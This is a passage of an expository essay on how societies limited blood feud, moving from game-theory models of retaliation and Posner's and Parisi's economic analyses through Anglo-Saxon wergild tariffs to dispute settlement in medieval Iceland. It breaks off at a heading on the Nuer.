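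Game theorists know this problem from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or to defect, that is, to gain at the other's expense. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other's previous move. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes how a single mistake can leave two such players taking turns to defect, with no realistic prospect of returning to mutual cooperation.

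One remedy is generosity, in which a player sometimes overlooks a defection, bringing the average m below 1. Another is contrition, in which a player who defected by mistake does not retaliate when punished for it. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that contrition restores cooperation faster than generosity when the other players have also adapted to mistakes. In a more recent strategy, from *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020), a player punishes a defection once, and a player who defected by mistake accepts the punishment, after which both cooperate again.

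Posner's *Retribution and Related Concepts of Punishment* (1980) describes customs that work the same way. They limit the avenger to an injury no worse than the original and forbid the wrongdoer to avenge it in turn. The limit alone gives m = 1, and the ban on a further reply ends the retaliation. The Ifugao rule of a life for a life set the limit but did not end the retaliation.

The two sides also need to agree on how to measure harm. Suppose each overestimates its own injuries by 10 percent. Both believe they are retaliating one for one, but m is 1.1, and by the eighth reply a blow does more than twice the harm of the first. Forbidding the wrongdoer to avenge a proportionate injury won't stop the feud, because he will insist that his injury was disproportionate. To end a feud, a cap needs both finality and a measure of harm that the two sides accept or that someone else can impose on them.

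### When one for one is enough to deter

A cap that ended every feud might still deter too few offenders. Posner starts from the economist's view that an offender's expected penalty should equal the harm he does, or p·f = C, where p is the chance of punishment, f the penalty and C the harm. When half of all offenders escape punishment, the penalty has to be twice the harm. A penalty equal to the harm is right only when almost nobody escapes. Posner thinks such near-certain punishment was common in early societies, where people had little privacy.

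Victims left to themselves would often go further than one for one, since killing an attacker can be easier and safer than wounding him. A dead man can't testify or retaliate, although his family may take revenge. Posner grants that harsher retaliation could reduce crime, since people would spit at one another less often if they risked death for it. But he objects that such penalties are needlessly severe where offenders seldom escape.

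Posner concludes that proportionate retaliation is useful to society when victims and their families enforce the law themselves and usually catch the offender. It becomes less useful as officials take over, because they work for pay and don't need a desire for revenge to motivate them. But he adds that even public enforcement relies partly on that desire. Victims report crimes and testify without payment, although their help is unlikely to protect them from future crimes.

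Equal retaliation can deter even when many offenders escape, if the crime hurts the victim much more than it benefits the offender. Parisi and colleagues express this condition as p > B/H, where p is the probability of retaliation, B the offender's gain and H the victim's loss. A man who would gain 2 from an injury that costs his victim 10 has reason to hold back if he expects retaliation more than one time in five. A thief who would gain 9 from goods worth 10 to their owner has reason to hold back only if he expects it more than nine times in ten.

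Retaliation capped at one for one could therefore deter maiming fairly well but would do little against theft, and Parisi and colleagues use this to explain why ancient laws made thieves repay several times over. In Exodus 22, a thief who has slaughtered or sold a stolen animal owes five oxen for an ox and four sheep for a sheep, but only double if the animal is found alive in his possession. The higher rate makes sense because a thief who no longer has the animal is harder to catch. Parisi and colleagues also argue that sheep carried a higher penalty than oxen because people ate them, but this part of their explanation fails because they reverse the two figures.

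In *The Genesis of Liability in Ancient Law*, Parisi (2000) asked whether a limit of one for one deterred too little. He placed the limit in a sequence of four phases. Victims first retaliated as they chose, then the talion limited them, then offenders bought off the talion with blood money, and finally fixed penalties replaced both. He saw the talion as the turning point from retaliation to compensation. Early Mesopotamian payments in silver fit this order badly.

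### Revenge and social distance

Another difficulty with the sequence is that many societies have used revenge and compensation at the same time. Zdybel, in *Coexistence of Retribution and Compensation in Early Law* (2025), explains the choice between them by social distance, meaning how closely kinship, trade and other contact connect the two sides.

Zdybel argues that distant groups take severe and even exaggerated revenge on each other because each needs a reputation for resolve to deter predators. Between groups with closer ties, spectacular revenge matters less for reputation, and compensation becomes the usual remedy. Among very close kin, compensation stops working because they share each other's gains and losses, so a payment only moves wealth around within the family. Punishment then returns in a mild form, such as ostracism or expulsion, that is just severe enough to deter deliberate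 wrongs.

The sociologist Donald Black had described much of this pattern earlier, in *Compensation and the Social Structure of Misfortune* (1987), drawing on a cross-cultural study of homicide. In that study, compensation was less common between people who were extremely close or extremely distant. Among the Lugbara of Uganda, a man who killed someone in a fight within his own major lineage gave two bulls and two cows to the victim's sons. A killing by someone outside the clan called for violent retaliation, and if the killer came from especially far away, the avengers sometimes mutilated and ate the person they killed.

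Posner had stressed wealth, arguing that for most of history compensation wasn't worth pursuing because people had too little to hand over. Black replies that poor offenders could pay in labour, as Yurok debtors in California did by becoming slaves. Lack of wealth also can't explain why the Lugbara, with the same herds, paid for some killings and avenged others.

If Zdybel is right, a one-for-one cap is hardest to maintain between distant groups, where it would help most. These groups gain the most from exaggerated revenge, which pushes m above 1, and they are the least likely to agree on how to measure harm or to share an elder who could declare the matter closed.

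The evidence about close kin supports Zdybel less well. Among the Bedouin of Cyrenaica, in Libya, a man who killed someone in his own camp usually went into temporary exile, which fits the prediction of mild punishment. But when a Lugbara man killed his brother, his kin demanded neither revenge nor blood money. *The Rise and Fall of Communal Liability in Ancient Law* (Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci, 2004) gives a simpler reason for such inaction: the clan had already lost a member, and punishing the killer would have added to its loss.

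## Wergild and the king's peace in Anglo-Saxon England

Early English kings published compensation tariffs, fixed lists of payments for deaths and injuries, which gave feuding families the common measure of harm needed to limit revenge. The payment for a death, called the wergild or "man-price", rose with the dead person's rank. The oldest English tariff is in the laws that Æthelberht, king of Kent, issued in about 600, soon after missionaries from Rome reached his kingdom. These laws are the earliest known text in English and survive in a single copy from about 1120.

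### Æthelberht's prices

The table gives some of the payments in Kentish shillings, as Oliver (2002), in *Æthelberht’s “Code”*, translates them.

| Loss | Payment |
|---|---|
| Life of an ordinary free person | 100 |
| Eye | 50 |
| Foot | 50 |
| Thumb | 20 |
| Forefinger | 9 |
| Middle finger | 4 |
| Ring finger | 6 |
| Little finger | 11 |
| Each of the four front teeth | 6 |
| The tooth beside them | 4 |
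| The next tooth | 3 |
| Any other tooth | 1 |

Compensation for the loss of all five fingers came to 50 shillings, the same as for a foot. The most expensive injury was the destruction of a man's genitals, which cost three times the payment for killing him. A black bruise cost 30 sceattas (a smaller coin, 20 to the shilling) if it showed outside the clothing but only 20 if clothing covered it. A man who broke another's thigh paid 12 shillings, but if the victim became lame, the lawmakers set no fixed price and required friends to arbitrate.

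For an ordinary wound, the attacker paid only the victim's side. Someone who killed a free man paid 100 shillings to the dead man's kin and 50 to the king as a "lord-payment". The king also received 50 shillings from anyone who violated his protection, which covered his household and guests.

The killer had to hand over 20 shillings at the open grave and pay the full price within 40 nights. If he fled the country, his kinsmen owed half.

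These sums were very large. The Ames Foundation's *Aethelberht’s Laws*, a set of notes for a Harvard seminar, values 100 Kentish shillings at 400 sheep, using London prices from the early tenth century. Hardly any ordinary farmers, and very few kin groups, could have raised that much. The notes therefore cast doubt on whether the official amounts resembled what people paid.

### Taking money without shame

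In an essay accompanying Oliver's translation, A. W. B. Simpson argues that Æthelberht wanted to give families an alternative to revenge. Kin had a duty to retaliate, and it was dishonourable not to. Bargaining between two angry families was also difficult and dangerous. A fixed price removed the need to bargain, and a family that accepted the king's figure was harder to accuse of selling its dead too cheaply.

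Simpson thinks the Church inspired this change. King Alfred wrote almost three centuries later that, after the English became Christian, church synods had allowed lords to take money "without sin" for almost every first offence. Theodore, a seventh-century archbishop of Canterbury, required seven or ten years' penance from a man who killed to avenge a relative, but halved it if he paid the legal price to the family of the man he had killed.

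The Church may have encouraged payment, but it probably did not invent the tariff. According to the Ames Foundation notes, the list of injuries runs from head to toe and contains more archaic language than the rest of the laws, so it may come from an older text that people knew by heart. Simpson himself accepts that families were already settling some wrongs for money. He also thinks the tariff was optional at first, so a family could still choose revenge.

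### Agreement about the value of body parts

A tariff works better if both sides find its prices reasonable. *Laws about bodily damage originate from shared intuitions* (Wee, Sznycer and Krems, 2025) examines whether people agree on what body parts are worth. The researchers recruited 614 people online in the United States and India and analysed answers from 509, after excluding those who failed checks or had studied medicine or law.

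Participants rated up to 39 items, such as a foot, a canine tooth or the hearing in one ear. Each person answered one of seven questions about the items. For example, one group estimated how hard it would be to manage without each part, and another decided how much compensation an injured employee should receive. No participant saw the legal payments. The researchers compared the ratings with Æthelberht's tariff, a thirteenth-century code from the Baltic island of Gotland, and modern workers' compensation rules from Indiana, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

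The Americans' ratings had an average correlation of 0.82 with Æthelberht's payments, and the Indians' ratings 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. The average correlation among the five codes was higher, at 0.87. For the five fingers, which are much alike, the ratings also generally correlated positively with the codes, but only some of those correlations were statistically significant.

Some participants imagined losing body parts through an acquaintance's recklessness and rated their own anger. Others imagined causing the loss and guessed how angry the acquaintance would be. The two groups ranked the parts in much the same order. Such agreement would help a victim and an attacker settle, because they would need to argue only about the general level of payment, not the worth of each finger and tooth. A king whose prices contradicted this ranking would probably have had trouble getting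 people to use them.

However, a correlation stays the same if every price doubles, so the study can't show that 50 shillings seemed a fair price for an eye, or that a family would have taken it instead of revenge. It also doesn't explain why, in later Kentish law, a noble's life cost three times as much as a commoner's.

Wee and colleagues conclude that laws about injury come from shared intuitions, which may be part of human nature. They acknowledge that people might instead learn from experience which body parts they need most, or that different cultures might have inherited their values from a common ancestor. Five codes are also a small sample, and older laws, such as those of Eshnunna, list too few body parts for a useful comparison.

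### From a killing to a settlement

Æthelberht's laws contain little about procedure. The second law code of Edmund, who ruled England from 939 to 946, and a related text called *Wergeld* contain more. Lambert (2009), in *Protection, Feud and Royal Power*, combines the two to work out how families were expected to settle a killing. Suppose the dead man was a thegn, a noble with a wergild of 1,200 West Saxon shillings, each worth five pence.

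The killer could not safely go near the dead man's family, so he used an advocate. He promised the advocate that he would pay, and the advocate promised the family that the killer would do so. The family then guaranteed the killer's safety so that he could come and make the pledge himself. He had to find twelve men to stand surety for the money, eight from his father's kin and four from his mother's.

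Next, all the kin on both sides pledged together on a single weapon to uphold the king's *mund*, or protection. Anyone who then broke the truce wronged the king as well as the other family. Under Edmund's code, the offender lost all his property, and the king decided whether he lived.

Payments followed at intervals of 21 days. The first, *healsfang*, was 120 shillings and went only to the dead man's children, brothers and father. The second, *manbot*, compensated the dead man's lord for losing him. The third, *fihtwite*, was a fine for fighting, which went to the king or to a lord who had acquired the right to it. The first instalment of the main wergild came nine weeks after the *healsfang*, and the rest followed by a date that leading local men set. Once the killer's side had paid everything, the families could part "in love" if they wanted full friendship.

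The next table shows what each killing would have cost in West Saxon shillings. It uses the rates of Ine, king of Wessex from 688 to 726, because later laws don't state the amount of the fine. A ceorl was an ordinary free man.

| Payment | Recipient | Ceorl killed | Thegn killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wergild | Dead man's kin | 200 | 1,200 |
| *Manbot* | Dead man's lord | 30 | 120 |
| *Fihtwite* | King or a privileged lord | 120 | 120 |
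| Total | | 350 | 1,440 |

At tenth-century London prices, a shilling bought one sheep, so killing even a ceorl cost the equivalent of 350 sheep. The ceorl's kin received only 57 percent of the total payment, compared with 83 percent for a thegn's kin, because the fine was the same in both cases.

People probably treated these figures as a starting point for negotiation. Edmund ordered that nobody be let off the *manbot* or the fine, which suggests that lords had been forgiving them. King Edgar, who ruled soon afterwards, told judges to reduce payments to a level people could bear. Families could also pay in kind, and Ine's laws mention weapons, armour and slaves.

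### The threat behind the payment

If the killer refused to pay, the dead man's family could take revenge. Lambert finds nothing in the laws to suggest that royal officers would collect a wergild by force. The family may have been able to claim it in court, but if the killer ignored the court, they still had to frighten him into paying. Laws that Archbishop Wulfstan of York wrote in the early eleventh century required the king to act as kinsman to any foreigner or cleric who had no other protector. If such a man was killed, the king had to obtain compensation or avenge him, as a family would have done.

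A guild of thegns in Cambridge, whose rules date from the late tenth or the eleventh century, made the same threat on behalf of its members. Anyone who killed a member owed £8. If the killer scorned to pay, the whole guild had to avenge the dead man and share the consequences. If a member killed a man with a 1,200-shilling wergild because he had to avenge an insult, each of the others contributed half a mark toward the cost. But a member who killed "foolishly and wantonly" had to face the consequences alone.

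As with Ifugao fines, payment depended partly on how much the offender's side had to fear from the victim's kin, so the tariff protected a man with many armed relatives better than a man with the same wergild but fewer armed relatives.

Very powerful families could ignore the tariff. In 1016 a Yorkshire lord called Thurbrand, with King Cnut's connivance, ambushed and killed Uhtred, earl of Bamburgh, as he entered the king's hall. Uhtred's son Ealdred then killed Thurbrand. Ealdred and Thurbrand's son Carl tried for some time to kill each other before they made peace, swore brotherhood and apparently set out together for Rome. Their journey was delayed, and in 1038 Carl entertained Ealdred at his hall and then killed him in the woods nearby. In the winter of 1073–74, Ealdred's grandson Waltheof sent men who caught Carl's sons and grandsons feasting together and massacred them, sparing only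 one.

There is no sign that anyone in this feud paid a wergild or suffered a royal penalty. Lambert warns against treating it as typical, since the men involved were among the greatest in the kingdom and English kings were weak in Northumbria. But it is the only good example from the period. The monks and clergy who kept most of the records were mainly interested in land and had little reason to write about fights between farmers.

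### Ine, Alfred and Edmund

Kings gradually claimed a larger part in these quarrels. Ine demanded his 120-shilling fine even for a fight in an open field. Men who fought in his house lost all their property, and he decided whether they lived. Kings also began to collect wergild, which killers paid to escape their victims' families, from thieves who wanted to escape royal punishment. Wihtred, a Kentish king of the 690s, could execute a captured thief, sell him into slavery or free him in return for his own wergild (Sides, 2017, *A Life's Worth*). Ine also let thieves buy their lives in this way.

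In the late ninth century, Alfred tried to slow revenge down. A man who knew that his enemy was at home had to ask him for justice before fighting him. If he was strong enough, he could surround the house, but he could not attack for seven nights as long as the enemy stayed inside. If the enemy then surrendered his weapons, the besieger had to keep him unharmed for another thirty nights while news went to his relatives and friends. This gave them more than a month to negotiate. A man too weak to mount a siege had to ask the ealdorman, the king's chief officer in the district, for help, and then the king, before fighting. Alfred still allowed men to fight for their lord, or for a relative who had been wrongfully attacked, as long as they did not fight their own lord.

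Edmund tried to limit collective liability. Under his second code, a killer was to bear the feud alone unless his friends helped him pay the full wergild within twelve months. His relatives could disown him, and if they then gave him neither food nor shelter, nobody could take revenge on them. A relative who sheltered him after disowning him lost all his property to the king and became a target for revenge. Any of the dead man's kin who attacked the killer's other relatives after they had disowned him lost everything he owned and became an enemy of the king and all the king's friends.

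Earlier laws had reduced what relatives owed when a killer fled, but Edmund let them avoid payment entirely. This spared innocent relatives but could leave the dead man's family with nothing if the killer fled. The historian Patrick Wormald thought Edmund had seriously reduced an injured family's chance of redress.

Lambert doubts that many people used the new rule. Relatives who disowned a killer might look like cowards, and they were safe only if the king was willing and able to punish anyone who attacked them. Edmund died of a stab wound in 946, at most three and a half years after he issued the code. No later Anglo-Saxon code repeats the rule.

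### The dispute over royal control of homicide

The king's peace was at first the protection that a king gave to particular people, places and occasions. Lambert argues that kings before 1066 gained power over violence mainly by adding to this list. They punished attacks on people in their homes and on those who had taken refuge in a church or a royal stronghold. They protected lords from their own men, and families from each other once both had pledged to uphold the king's *mund*. They also punished secret killings, whoever the victim was. By 1066 it was fairly hard to attack someone seriously without offending the king. But in Lambert's view, an open killing that broke none of these protections was still a matter for the families and lords.

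Even limited protections could be hard to enforce. Æthelstan, Edmund's predecessor, tried to protect people who killed thieves by threatening the thieves' avengers with death or outlawry, but some powerful families ignored him. He finally ordered such families to leave their districts and go wherever he sent them, and anyone who came back could be killed as a thief.

Wormald believed royal control went much further. He wrote that Edmund had prohibited feud in principle, and suggested that the English state had begun to claim Weber's monopoly of legitimate violence. He noted that records from after the Norman Conquest of 1066 describe feuds, while similar earlier records describe only punished homicides. On this view, the Normans brought feud back to England.

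Wormald collected nine Anglo-Saxon cases of homicide. Lambert replies that seven were not ordinary killings. In five the victim was probably under royal protection, as a king's reeve would have been. One man had killed in defence of a thief, and one case was an infanticide that involved no royal punishment. In the eighth, a charter of 998 records that a man called Wistan had forfeited land to the king for "wrongful" killing, but not what made it wrongful. In the ninth, Osgot was outlawed for killing a man called Styrcyr and then gave up land to the abbot of Peterborough rather than the king.

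Another historian, Naomi Hurnard, found support for a royal crime of homicide in *Leges Henrici Primi*, a law book from the 1110s, which lists homicide among the offences for which people paid their own wergild to the king. But the same book plainly states elsewhere that a slain Englishman's wergild goes to his relatives. Wulfstan, writing laws some seventy years after Edmund's reign, also assumed that feud was still lawful. If a cleric accused of a killing could not clear himself, his relatives had to pay compensation or bear the feud with him.

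Lambert has the better case. A general royal ban on homicide would have been a major change, and kings are unlikely to have introduced one without mentioning it in any of their laws. Two brief land records are not enough to prove it. But the evidence for feud is also thin, because it consists mostly of rules, which don't show how often families took revenge, accepted money or did nothing.

### Felony and the victims' families

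The change to royal punishment came in the twelfth century. In 1130 the royal treasury recorded that William FitzRoger owed two marks of gold, worth £12, to have peace over the death of William del Rotur. He still had to answer any case brought against him. Hurnard took this as a royal pardon for a crime. Lambert thinks FitzRoger was at least partly buying protection against the dead man's relatives, who could still seek compensation but could not take revenge.

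Lambert dates the decisive change to around 1166, when Henry II began a campaign against crime with a set of orders called the Assize of Clarendon. The orders refer to murderers, a word that in earlier law had meant only people who killed in secret. Accounts of miracles from the next few years suggest that officials now applied it to killers in general. One describes royal officers tracking down men accused of homicide and theft, jailing them and listing their names for the judges. In another, a woman in York accused of homicide failed an ordeal in 1177 and was condemned to death, but Saint William intervened. The writers wanted to glorify their saints, but they had no obvious reason to invent the prosecutions.

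By the thirteenth century all killings and the more serious forms of violence were felonies, and a felon forfeited his life and property. The killer's wealth now went to the Crown, and the dead man's family no longer had a standard claim to a wergild. A ceorl's wergild had been 200 shillings, enough to buy 200 sheep or 33 oxen at tenth-century prices. Under the older procedure, the dead man's children had been among the first to be paid.

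Families also lost much of their power to decide how a case ended. The historian Paul Hyams found that thirteenth-century royal officials learned of nearly all unnatural deaths and discouraged most attempts to settle them privately. A widow who preferred compensation in cattle to the killer's hanging could no longer count on receiving it.

Families too weak to threaten revenge lost less, because they had never been sure of receiving a wergild, and royal officials could now pursue the killer for them. Some private compensation continued. The historian Michael Clanchy argues that thirteenth-century royal judges found it very hard to impose their decisions on unwilling parties, who often had to settle their disputes by private agreement.

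## Medieval Iceland: courts without an executive

Settlers, many from Norway, occupied Iceland between about 870 and 930 and founded a society with courts but no king. This society, the Icelandic Free State, lasted until 1262–64. It had a legislature and a large body of law, but no police or public prosecutor. Its only paid official was the lawspeaker, who told anyone who asked what the law was and recited it at the Althing, a general assembly that met for two weeks each summer.

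Every householder had to attach himself to a chieftain. A chieftain had a vote in the legislature and the right to appoint judges, and he could sell these rights, give them away or leave them to his heirs. Thirty-six judges sat in each of the Althing's four regional courts, called quarter courts. A verdict needed the agreement of thirty-one, so six dissenters could block it. A Fifth Court later decided deadlocked cases by majority.

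The quarter courts grew out of a feud that Lindow (1995) retells in *Bloodfeud and Scandinavian Mythology* from Ari Thorgilsson, Iceland's earliest historian. The chieftain Thord Gellir was prosecuting men who had burned an in-law of his to death. He had to sue at the local assembly in his opponents' district, where the two sides fought and a man died. They fought again at the Althing. Thord then complained publicly about how hard it was to get a fair hearing at an unfamiliar assembly, and the Icelanders set up the new courts but gave no one the job of enforcing their judgments.

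### Hrafnkel and the shepherd's father

*Hrafnkel's Saga*, written in the thirteenth century about events some three hundred years earlier, follows a killing through the whole legal process. Hrafnkel, a chieftain in eastern Iceland, had sworn to kill anyone who rode his favourite stallion without permission. His shepherd Einar rode it to look for lost sheep. Hrafnkel killed him with an axe, then went home and reported what he had done.

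Hrafnkel avoided a worse charge by reporting the killing. Grágás, the collection of Free State laws, treated a concealed or unacknowledged killing as murder. It also contained detailed procedures for announcing a killing (Miller 1983, *Choosing the Avenger*). A killer who stayed silent could not raise a defence later, even a strong one. A man could, for example, lawfully kill anyone who sexually assaulted his wife, daughter, mother, sister, foster-daughter or foster-mother.

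The right to prosecute a killing belonged first to the victim's son. The historian Jenny Jochens points out that women and boys under sixteen could not bring such a case. The claim for Einar's killing fell to his father, Thorbjorn, a poor farmer. Hrafnkel said he never paid compensation, but he offered to support Thorbjorn for the rest of his life. Thorbjorn asked for arbitrators to set the terms instead. Hrafnkel refused because this would have treated them as equals.

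Thorbjorn then handed the case to his nephew Sam, who knew the law. At the Althing one chieftain after another turned Sam away, until two powerful brothers from the west agreed to help. Their men crowded around the court so that Hrafnkel could not get near enough to defend himself, and the judges sentenced him to full outlawry.

A full outlaw lost his property and the protection of the law for life. Anyone could lawfully kill him, and nobody could lawfully help him. Neighbours expected the man who had won the case to kill him. Other outlaws also had a reason to, because an outlaw who killed three other outlaws went free. Lesser outlawry meant three years' exile.

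Hrafnkel went home and carried on as before. In the saga, someone tells Sam that all he has gained from his lawsuit is that "you may call him an outlaw". A special court was supposed to confiscate an outlaw's property two weeks after the judgment. It set aside his wife's share, then gave half of the rest to the man who had won the case and half to the men of the district or quarter.

Sam could hold this court only because the brothers came with armed men. They seized Hrafnkel in bed at dawn, hung him up by the tendons of his heels, and offered him a choice between death and the loss of his farm and chieftaincy. He chose to live. Some years later, when he had grown rich again, he killed Sam's brother, surprised Sam in bed and took everything back. The two western brothers declined to fight for Sam a second time. The judgment had made it lawful to attack Hrafnkel and unlawful to help him, but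 Sam still had to find men to enforce it.

### Keeping score

A lawsuit could also be one side's turn in a feud. Lindow points out that Thord Gellir might have killed someone from the other side instead of suing, and would still have been following the rules. Miller's 1990 study of the sagas, *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking*, treats vengeance, law and peacemaking as parts of a single process. Dunn (2016), in *Fjorn's Notes on Bloodtaking and Peacemaking*, summarises Miller's account of that process as a balanced exchange in which two groups take turns injuring each other, keep score, and hold one another's members collectively liable. Icelanders described feud in the language of gift-giving, since an injury, like a gift, called for a return.

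*Njal's Saga* contains an almost schematic example. Njal and Gunnar were friends, but their wives, Bergthora and Hallgerd, were enemies. TheCollector's *How Blood Feuds Ended the Viking Age in Iceland* lists the killings in order:

| Victim | Victim's side | Killer |
|---|---|---|
| Svart, a woodcutter | Njal's | Kol, Gunnar's slave |
| Kol | Gunnar's | Atli, hired by Bergthora |
| Atli | Njal's | Brynjolf, hired by Hallgerd |
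| Brynjolf | Gunnar's | Thord, Bergthora's kinsman |
| Thord | Njal's | Sigmund, Hallgerd's kinsman, and his friend Skjold |
| Sigmund and Skjold | Gunnar's | Njal's sons |

The two sides took strict turns killing, and their losses stayed almost equal. But the victims rose in rank from servants to kinsmen, so each death was harder to settle than the one before. Njal and Gunnar paid each other compensation and stayed friends, but the payments did not stop the killings. In Miller's explanation, an Icelander "could not get even without going one better". Men competed for honour, and a man who only matched his opponent's blow had not shown that he was better.

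The avenger also had much freedom in choosing whom to kill. The killer might be dead, outlawed or too dangerous to approach, or he might rank too low for his death to make up for the victim's. Avengers therefore sometimes killed his relatives or companions, or even people who had laughed at an insult. A Norwegian law that reached Iceland in about 1270 condemned the "barbaric custom" of killing the best man in the killer's family when that man was innocent and knew nothing of the crime.

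Women, children and old men were unsuitable targets for revenge, although boys began to lose this protection at about twelve. Church grounds were off limits, and a special peace covered assemblies and holy days. Grágás had rules on the timing of revenge, but in the sagas the avenger chooses when to act. Waiting could give him a better opportunity, but people thought less of him if he waited too long.

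Neighbours helped to enforce these limits. Both sides needed supporters, for lawsuits as much as for fights, and a man who killed someone popular, or killed too many people, found it harder to recruit them. People who had no part in a quarrel were also obliged to break up fights. These pressures were only a weak restraint on a chieftain who already had plenty of men.

### Settling by arbitration

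Most major disputes ended in arbitration, in which both sides agreed to let someone else decide the terms. Sigurðsson, in *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland*, distinguishes arbitrators from mediators, who arranged a truce and persuaded the two sides to negotiate. Mediators often had friends or relatives in both camps and could not support one without betraying the other. Arbitrators were usually at least as powerful as the people in the dispute. In the cases Sigurðsson studied, chieftains took part in about three-quarters of the arbitrations, churchmen in a quarter and ordinary householders in a fifth, with some overlap.

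The two sides shook hands on their agreement to arbitrate and usually named equal numbers of arbitrators. If two arbitrators could not agree, Grágás required them to draw lots, and the winner swore an oath and announced the decision. Anyone who tried to influence an arbitrator faced three years' exile. Arbitrators could award only compensation, unless the parties had agreed beforehand to allow outlawry or the loss of land or a chieftaincy. A man could therefore submit to arbitration without risking his life or his farm, both of which he could lose in court.

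Arbitrators set the injuries on each side against each other and awarded compensation for the difference, rather than following a tariff like Æthelberht's. The amount depended heavily on how much prestige was at stake. Grágás included a schedule of payments between the two kin groups, out to fourth cousins, but many historians doubt that people used it.

In about 1180 a chieftain's wife tried to gouge out the eye of a rival, Hvamm-Sturla, and wounded him in the face. Her husband, Pall, granted Sturla self-judgement, the right to name his own compensation. People who received this privilege were expected to be moderate, but Sturla asked for 240 hundreds, the value of 240 cows. Pall turned to Jon Loptsson, the most powerful chieftain in the country, who eventually forced Sturla down to 30 hundreds. Jon softened the defeat by giving Sturla gifts and fostering his son Snorri.

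Another settlement, in about 1120, came close to failing. A chieftain called Thorgils had wounded Haflidi, who wanted vengeance and refused to negotiate. The men who would normally have intervened did nothing while the Althing's two weeks went by. *Viking Age Iceland* (Byock, 2022) recounts that a man with no part in the feud then told Haflidi how he had once faced a choice between honour and bloodshed. Haflidi finally accepted the right to set his own compensation, on condition that he could not demand outlawry, land or Thorgils's chieftaincy. Thorgils paid, then added five stud-horses, a gold ring and a cloak. The two men supported each other in important cases for the rest of their lives.

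Historians disagree about how often peace lasted like this. Sigurðsson argues that disputes usually ended within weeks or months and that Miller underestimates arbitration. In Miller's view, settlements bought time, because they dealt with one narrow claim and left the underlying hostility alone. They disagree partly because Sigurðsson deliberately groups all disputes together, including many that would never have led to a killing, while Miller is mainly interested in feuds. The exception Sigurðsson gives is a quarrel between the chieftains Hvamm-Sturla and Einar Thorgilsson that lasted about fourteen years. At one point courts sentenced both men to exile, and each confiscated the other's property. Einar later burned Sturla's farm. They made peace in 1172, after Einar lost a battle and the two strongest chieftains in Iceland arbitrated.

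### Friedman and the sale of claims

The economist David Friedman argued in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979) that this system could protect people too weak to enforce a judgment, because a victim could sell his claim against the wrongdoer or give it away, as Thorbjorn gave his to Sam. Suppose a strong man owes a poor farmer ten cows. The farmer can't collect them, so his claim is worth nothing to him. A chieftain who could collect them at a cost of four cows would gain six, and could pay the farmer anything up to that for the claim. He might also take the case for the prestige of winning it. In either case the wrongdoer pays, which makes attacking the poor less attractive even if the victim isn't vindictive.

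Competition between chieftains was supposed to keep them useful to their followers, because a farmer could leave a chieftain who failed him and join another. Sigurðsson agrees that this gave chieftains a strong reason to help, since turning one follower away showed the others that they could not rely on him. But he adds that it hardly mattered whether the follower was in the right. A poor man with a good case against another chieftain's friend could therefore expect that chieftain to oppose him.

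The terms could also be very bad. Byock's *Narrating Saga Feud* discusses a saga episode in which a farmer called Thord needed help from his chieftain, Brodd-Helgi, in a dispute over woodland. Helgi demanded Thord's inheritance in return, and Thord signed it over. In the example of the ten cows, the farmer gets close to six only if several chieftains want his claim. If only one does, he may get nothing, or have to pay for help as Thord did. The wrongdoer might still be punished, but the victim could end up poorer than if he had let the matter drop.

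Many Icelanders could not choose a chieftain. Gogłoza (2018), in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, criticises later libertarians who used Friedman's work to present Iceland as a free market in law. He points out that only 4,560 farmers had full rights in the early twelfth century, under 8 percent of a population of perhaps 60,000, although these were heads of household who could act for the people living with them. Servants and labourers had to follow their master's chieftain. A farmer needed special permission to choose a chieftain from another quarter, and tenants were under pressure to follow their landlords. People who could work but had no fixed home were worst off, since others could drive them away, castrate them or kill them without legal liability.

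Transferable claims helped some weak victims, and Friedman was right that private enforcement need not abandon them. But the help came from powerful men, who largely set the terms, and it worked best when victims had many such men to choose from.

### The sagas as evidence

Much of what historians know about how these disputes worked comes from sagas, which are literary narratives. The family sagas, which include those of Njal and Hrafnkel, describe events of about 930 to 1030 but date from centuries later. The plot of *Hrafnkel's Saga* may be largely invented. Miller thinks such sagas are still good evidence for the society their authors knew, because the authors had no reason to invent its social rules. The contemporary sagas, which include the stories of Hvamm-Sturla and Haflidi, cover the twelfth and thirteenth centuries and are closer to the events they describe. Both kinds concentrate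 on wealthy families and rarely mention quarrels between small farmers. Grágás shows what lawmakers wanted, which often differed from what people did.

Killings in medieval Iceland are very hard to count. Friedman estimated that even during the civil wars of the Free State's last half-century, the yearly rate of violent death was about the same as the American murder rate of the 1970s, roughly one person in 10,000. In a population of 60,000, that would be six deaths a year. The estimate relies on deaths that saga writers thought worth recording, so it probably leaves out some servants and poor farmers, and the size of the population is uncertain. No comparable figure exists for the earlier period, although Miller finds nothing in the sagas to suggest that people lived in constant fear.

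### Seven chieftains and a king

The system Friedman describes needed many rival chieftains, but by the 1220s there were only about seven. Ambitious men could buy, inherit or marry into chieftaincies. Tithes, which Icelanders paid after about 1097, gave some families another source of wealth. Half of the tithes went to local churches and their priests, and families often owned the churches.

As power gathered in fewer hands, a farmer who disliked his chieftain had fewer alternatives. Chieftains could also raise much larger forces, and they fought small wars instead of taking turns to kill a carefully chosen opponent. Ordinary people suffered most. Jon Loptsson had been able to discipline Hvamm-Sturla because Jon was stronger than either side and not part of the quarrel. Anyone like him must have been much harder to find when about seven chieftains were competing for the whole country. Sturla's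 descendants, the Sturlungs, were among the main contenders and gave their name to the period. His son Snorri, whom Jon had fostered to keep the peace, died in 1241 when a rival's men attacked his home.

The Norwegian king Hakon took advantage of these wars. Chieftains wanted his support against one another, so they became his retainers and gradually handed over their chieftaincies to him. The law of retainers required them to let the king, or men he appointed, settle their disputes. He gave his first such verdict in 1242. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted him as their ruler, and new law codes in 1271 and 1281 abolished the office of chieftain and introduced sheriffs and royal courts.

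According to Sigurðsson, Iceland's submission to the king brought peace. Leading families went on quarrelling, but they no longer fought battles like those of the previous forty years. As royal officials, men from these families now had to prosecute people they would once have defended. They no longer needed farmers' support to stay in power and had little reason to arbitrate. When Bishop Arni Thorlaksson began settling ordinary people's disputes by arbitration after 1269, the king's officials objected because they were losing their share of the fines.

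## The Nuer: mediators who could not compel

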